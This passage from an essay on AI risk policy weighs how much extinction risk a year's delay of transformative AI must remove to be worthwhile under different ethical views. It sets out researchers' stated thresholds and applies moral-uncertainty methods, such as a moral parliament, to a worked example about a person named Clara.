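Some rows are not directly comparable. The economic figures leave out deaths during the wait, and counting them could add about half a point to the thresholds. The figures for priority were calculated for a hypothetical world with one 20-year-old and one 80-year-old, where the threshold is 1.8 points even without any priority.

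At the middle rate of safety progress, a one-year delay lowers a 20% risk by one percentage point, enough to justify the delay in most rows. If the risk starts at 5%, the delay lowers it by a quarter of a point. That is still above the total view's threshold at that risk level, about 0.1 points, but below the 0.64 points required under the life-expectancy model for existing people. People with different ethical views can therefore often agree on a delay if they think AI is very dangerous, but not if they think the danger is modest.

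### Thresholds that researchers have stated

Grace (2025), in *Winning the power to lose*, argues that the stakes put most people on the same side, because everyone benefits from a great future and from not being dead. Barnett replied that his disagreements with others often come down to values, such as how bad it would be if a delay cost people their ageing parents. In the discussion that followed, he, Greenblatt and two other participants, Logan Riggs and Habryka, stated how much risk a year of delay should remove. Greenblatt had already given some figures in reply to Barnett (2023), in *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*

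| Who | Threshold for one year | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2023 | 0.01 to 0.1 points | The long-term future matters most |
| Greenblatt, 2023 | 1 point | Only existing people count, with strongly diminishing returns from better lives and from life beyond 500 years |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | 0.1 points | His overall view, including other dangers during the wait |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | 0.002 points | Deaths are the only cost of waiting |
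| Habryka, 2025 | 0.01 points | What a society would accept |
| Riggs, 2025 | 1 point | All living people count equally and nobody else counts |
| Barnett, 2025 | Nearer 1 than 0.1 points | Common sense, judged by how people behave |

These are quick judgments in online comments, and Greenblatt said he had low confidence about many of the moral questions. His range for people focused on the long term matches the total view's result for a background risk of 0.01% to 0.1% a year, and he reached it by the same reasoning. Riggs started from the share of people who die each year and rounded it up to 1%. Using the actual death rate and accounting for the chance that the transition fails anyway lowers his figure to about 0.6%.

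Greenblatt's two figures from 2025 differ fiftyfold because only the larger one accounts for what might happen during the delay. For that figure, he assumes that the United States is already acting strongly against the danger, and that each year carries about a 1% chance of a shock that leaves AI development under worse control. If such a shock raised transition risk by ten percentage points, each year of delay would add an expected 0.1 percentage points of risk. The smaller figure implies that he considers an existential catastrophe about 350 times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive.

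Barnett defended his figure by pointing out that societies spend far more on health care than on preventing extinction, run up large debts and have fewer children. Greenblatt answered that they also spend very little on research into ageing. He suggested starting from the yearly death rate of Americans in their thirties, about 0.25%, and halving it to allow for people's concern for their children. Barnett replied that much ordinary medicine slows ageing without being described that way, as do campaigns against smoking, and Greenblatt largely agreed. Habryka doubted that any government would knowingly accept a 0.1% risk of extinction to get AGI a year sooner. Greenblatt noted, however, that governments have tolerated the danger of nuclear weapons for decades, although they could reduce it by making some sacrifices.

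Barnett and Greenblatt's factual disagreement matters at least as much. Barnett put the chance that AI directly causes extinction within 30 years at about 4%, and doubted that a one-year pause would reduce it meaningfully, because safety research depends on people using the technology. Greenblatt thought a well-timed two-year pause might halve the risk of an AI takeover. If such a pause halved Barnett's 4%, cutting the risk by the same proportion each year, the first year would remove about 1.2 percentage points, more than any threshold the participants stated. If Barnett is right about pauses, a one-year delay might not reduce the risk enough to meet even the lowest thresholds.

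### A 1% risk repeated for a century

A participant in another online discussion objected to the one-point threshold, arguing that if people consistently slowed AI only when each year of delay removed more than one percentage point of extinction risk, they would probably be extinct within a century. With a 1% risk of extinction every year, the chance of surviving 100 years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of extinction.

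The usual reply is that people make this choice only once. After transformative AI arrives, there may be no further trade-off between human control of the future and longer lives. Success would also remove most of the reason to take the risk again, because if only one person in 1,400 died each year, people would gain very little by reaching the next technology a year sooner.

This answers the calculation, but it does not make a one-point threshold cautious. The threshold concerns how fast the risk is falling, and the risk at launch can be much higher. If safety work removes a fraction g of the risk each year, a year stops being worthwhile when the remaining risk is about

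r* / g

With safety progress of 10% a year, a one-point threshold means launching when the risk is about 10%, which takes about six and a half years from a starting risk of 20%. A threshold of 0.1 points means launching when the risk is about 1%. This is close to the earlier result for the total view, which used the same inputs as the example in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*.

The objection is stronger if AI advances through many dangerous steps that each improve medicine only a little. People would keep dying at nearly today's rate, so a view that counts only the living would keep justifying new gambles. At a 0.75% risk of extinction each year, the gambles might prevent as many expected deaths in each generation as they cause, but humanity would have a 53% chance of dying out within a century. That chance would trouble only someone who cares about more than the people alive at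 each step.

### Choosing while unsure

Many people find more than one of these views plausible. Suppose Clara expects a year of waiting to cut a 20% transition risk by 0.3 points. She divides her confidence among three views:

| View | Clara's confidence | Break-even | Net result of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 40% | 0.08 points | +0.22 points |
| Existing people only, by life expectancy | 35% | 0.53 points | −0.23 points |
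| Economic welfare, logarithmic utility | 25% | 1.1 points | −0.8 points |

The simplest method, which philosophers call "my favourite theory", is to follow the view you think is most likely. For Clara this is the total view, so she supports the delay. But the answer depends on how she sorts her beliefs. If she realises that half of the 40% she gives the total view belongs to the average view, the view that counts only existing people becomes the most likely. She then has to oppose the delay, even though she still gives 40% to views that favour it.

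She could instead multiply each view's net result by her confidence in it and add up the products, a method known as maximising expected choiceworthiness. To do this she must decide how the views' stakes compare. If she treats a catastrophe as equally bad on all three, the sum is

0.40 × 0.22 − 0.35 × 0.23 − 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.19

so she opposes the delay. With equal stakes, her overall threshold is simply the average of the three, weighted by confidence, which is 0.49 points.

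In a moral parliament, each view has delegates in proportion to Clara's confidence in it, and the delegates bargain before they vote. Bostrom has suggested that the interests of existing people could form one caucus in such a parliament. If the only options are a one-year delay and no delay, and the delegates make no deals, they reject the delay by 60 to 40.

Bargaining might produce a better proposal. Suppose safety work progresses fastest at the start, so that a three-month delay removes 0.2 of the 0.3 points. The thresholds for three months are a quarter of those for a year. The shorter delay is then worth 0.18 points on the total view and 0.07 on the view that counts existing people, and it passes by 75 to 25. It is still a slight net loss on the economic view, whose delegates might ask for more spending on clinical trials in return for their support.

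| Method | A year's delay or none | With three months as a further option |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the likeliest view | A year | A year |
| Weighted sum, equal stakes | None | Three months |
| Parliament | None | Three months |

A parliament can also include views without a break-even point. If Clara moved her 25% from the economic view to a strict 2% limit on imposed risk, the delegates would back the year's delay by 65 to 35, since a launch at 20% risk would far exceed the limit. It is not obvious how to include such a view in a weighted sum, because the limit does not specify how bad it would be to exceed it. The parliament's weakness is that nobody knows exactly how imaginary delegates would bargain, so two people with the same beliefs could predict different deals.

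### When one view outweighs the rest

The assumption of equal stakes is questionable. Clara could measure the losses in life-years instead. If only existing people count, a catastrophe destroys about 11,500 billion life-years. On the total view, with 8 billion people alive at any time for the next billion years, it destroys about 700,000 times as many. The total view then almost entirely determines the sum, and Clara supports the delay. She would support it even if she had only two-in-a-million confidence in the total view and placed the rest in the view that counts only existing people.

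Barnett suspects that many effective altruists would let 90% of humans die, for example of ageing, to cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. In the billion-year future, that reduction is worth nearly 8,000 times as many life-years as those people would lose, even if each could have lived another 1,400 years. He thinks people who reason this way value "the human species" far above actual human lives. Someone who finds the conclusion unacceptable has a reason to doubt either the total view or this way of comparing stakes.

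One remedy is to give the views equal influence by rescaling their stakes, so that the difference between the best and worst options is the same size under each view. With two options, this amounts to a vote weighted by Clara's confidence in each view, which goes 60 to 40 against the one-year delay. But if the total view is right, far more is at stake, and rescaling discards that information.

Another proposal is to ignore any view below a minimum level of confidence, such as 1%. This would stop a view given a two-in-a-million chance of being right from deciding everything, but it would make no difference to Clara, who gives the total view 40%. The cut-off is also arbitrary, and people could get around it by combining several unlikely views into one.

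Clara could also cap how much the size of the future matters, but the cap would have to be very low to change her answer. If the other two views have equal stakes, the weighted sum favours the delay once a catastrophe is a little more than three times as bad on the total view as on the others. Greenblatt's ratio is about 350.

The total view may not be the only one with enormous stakes. Greenblatt points out that if more resources always made existing people's lives proportionally better, they could use much of the universe to run huge numbers of happy copies of themselves. He therefore thinks the disagreement is mainly about diminishing returns, and less about whether future people count. A view that counts only suffering could have equally large stakes but favor the opposite choice. Clara would then have to compare two very large numbers, and small changes in her confidence could reverse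 the result.

A charity can avoid some of this by splitting its budget among the views it finds plausible, but transformative AI can have only one launch date. In Clara's case, letting the total view dominate leads to the fairly ordinary policy of waiting if a year's delay reduces risk by more than about 0.08 points.
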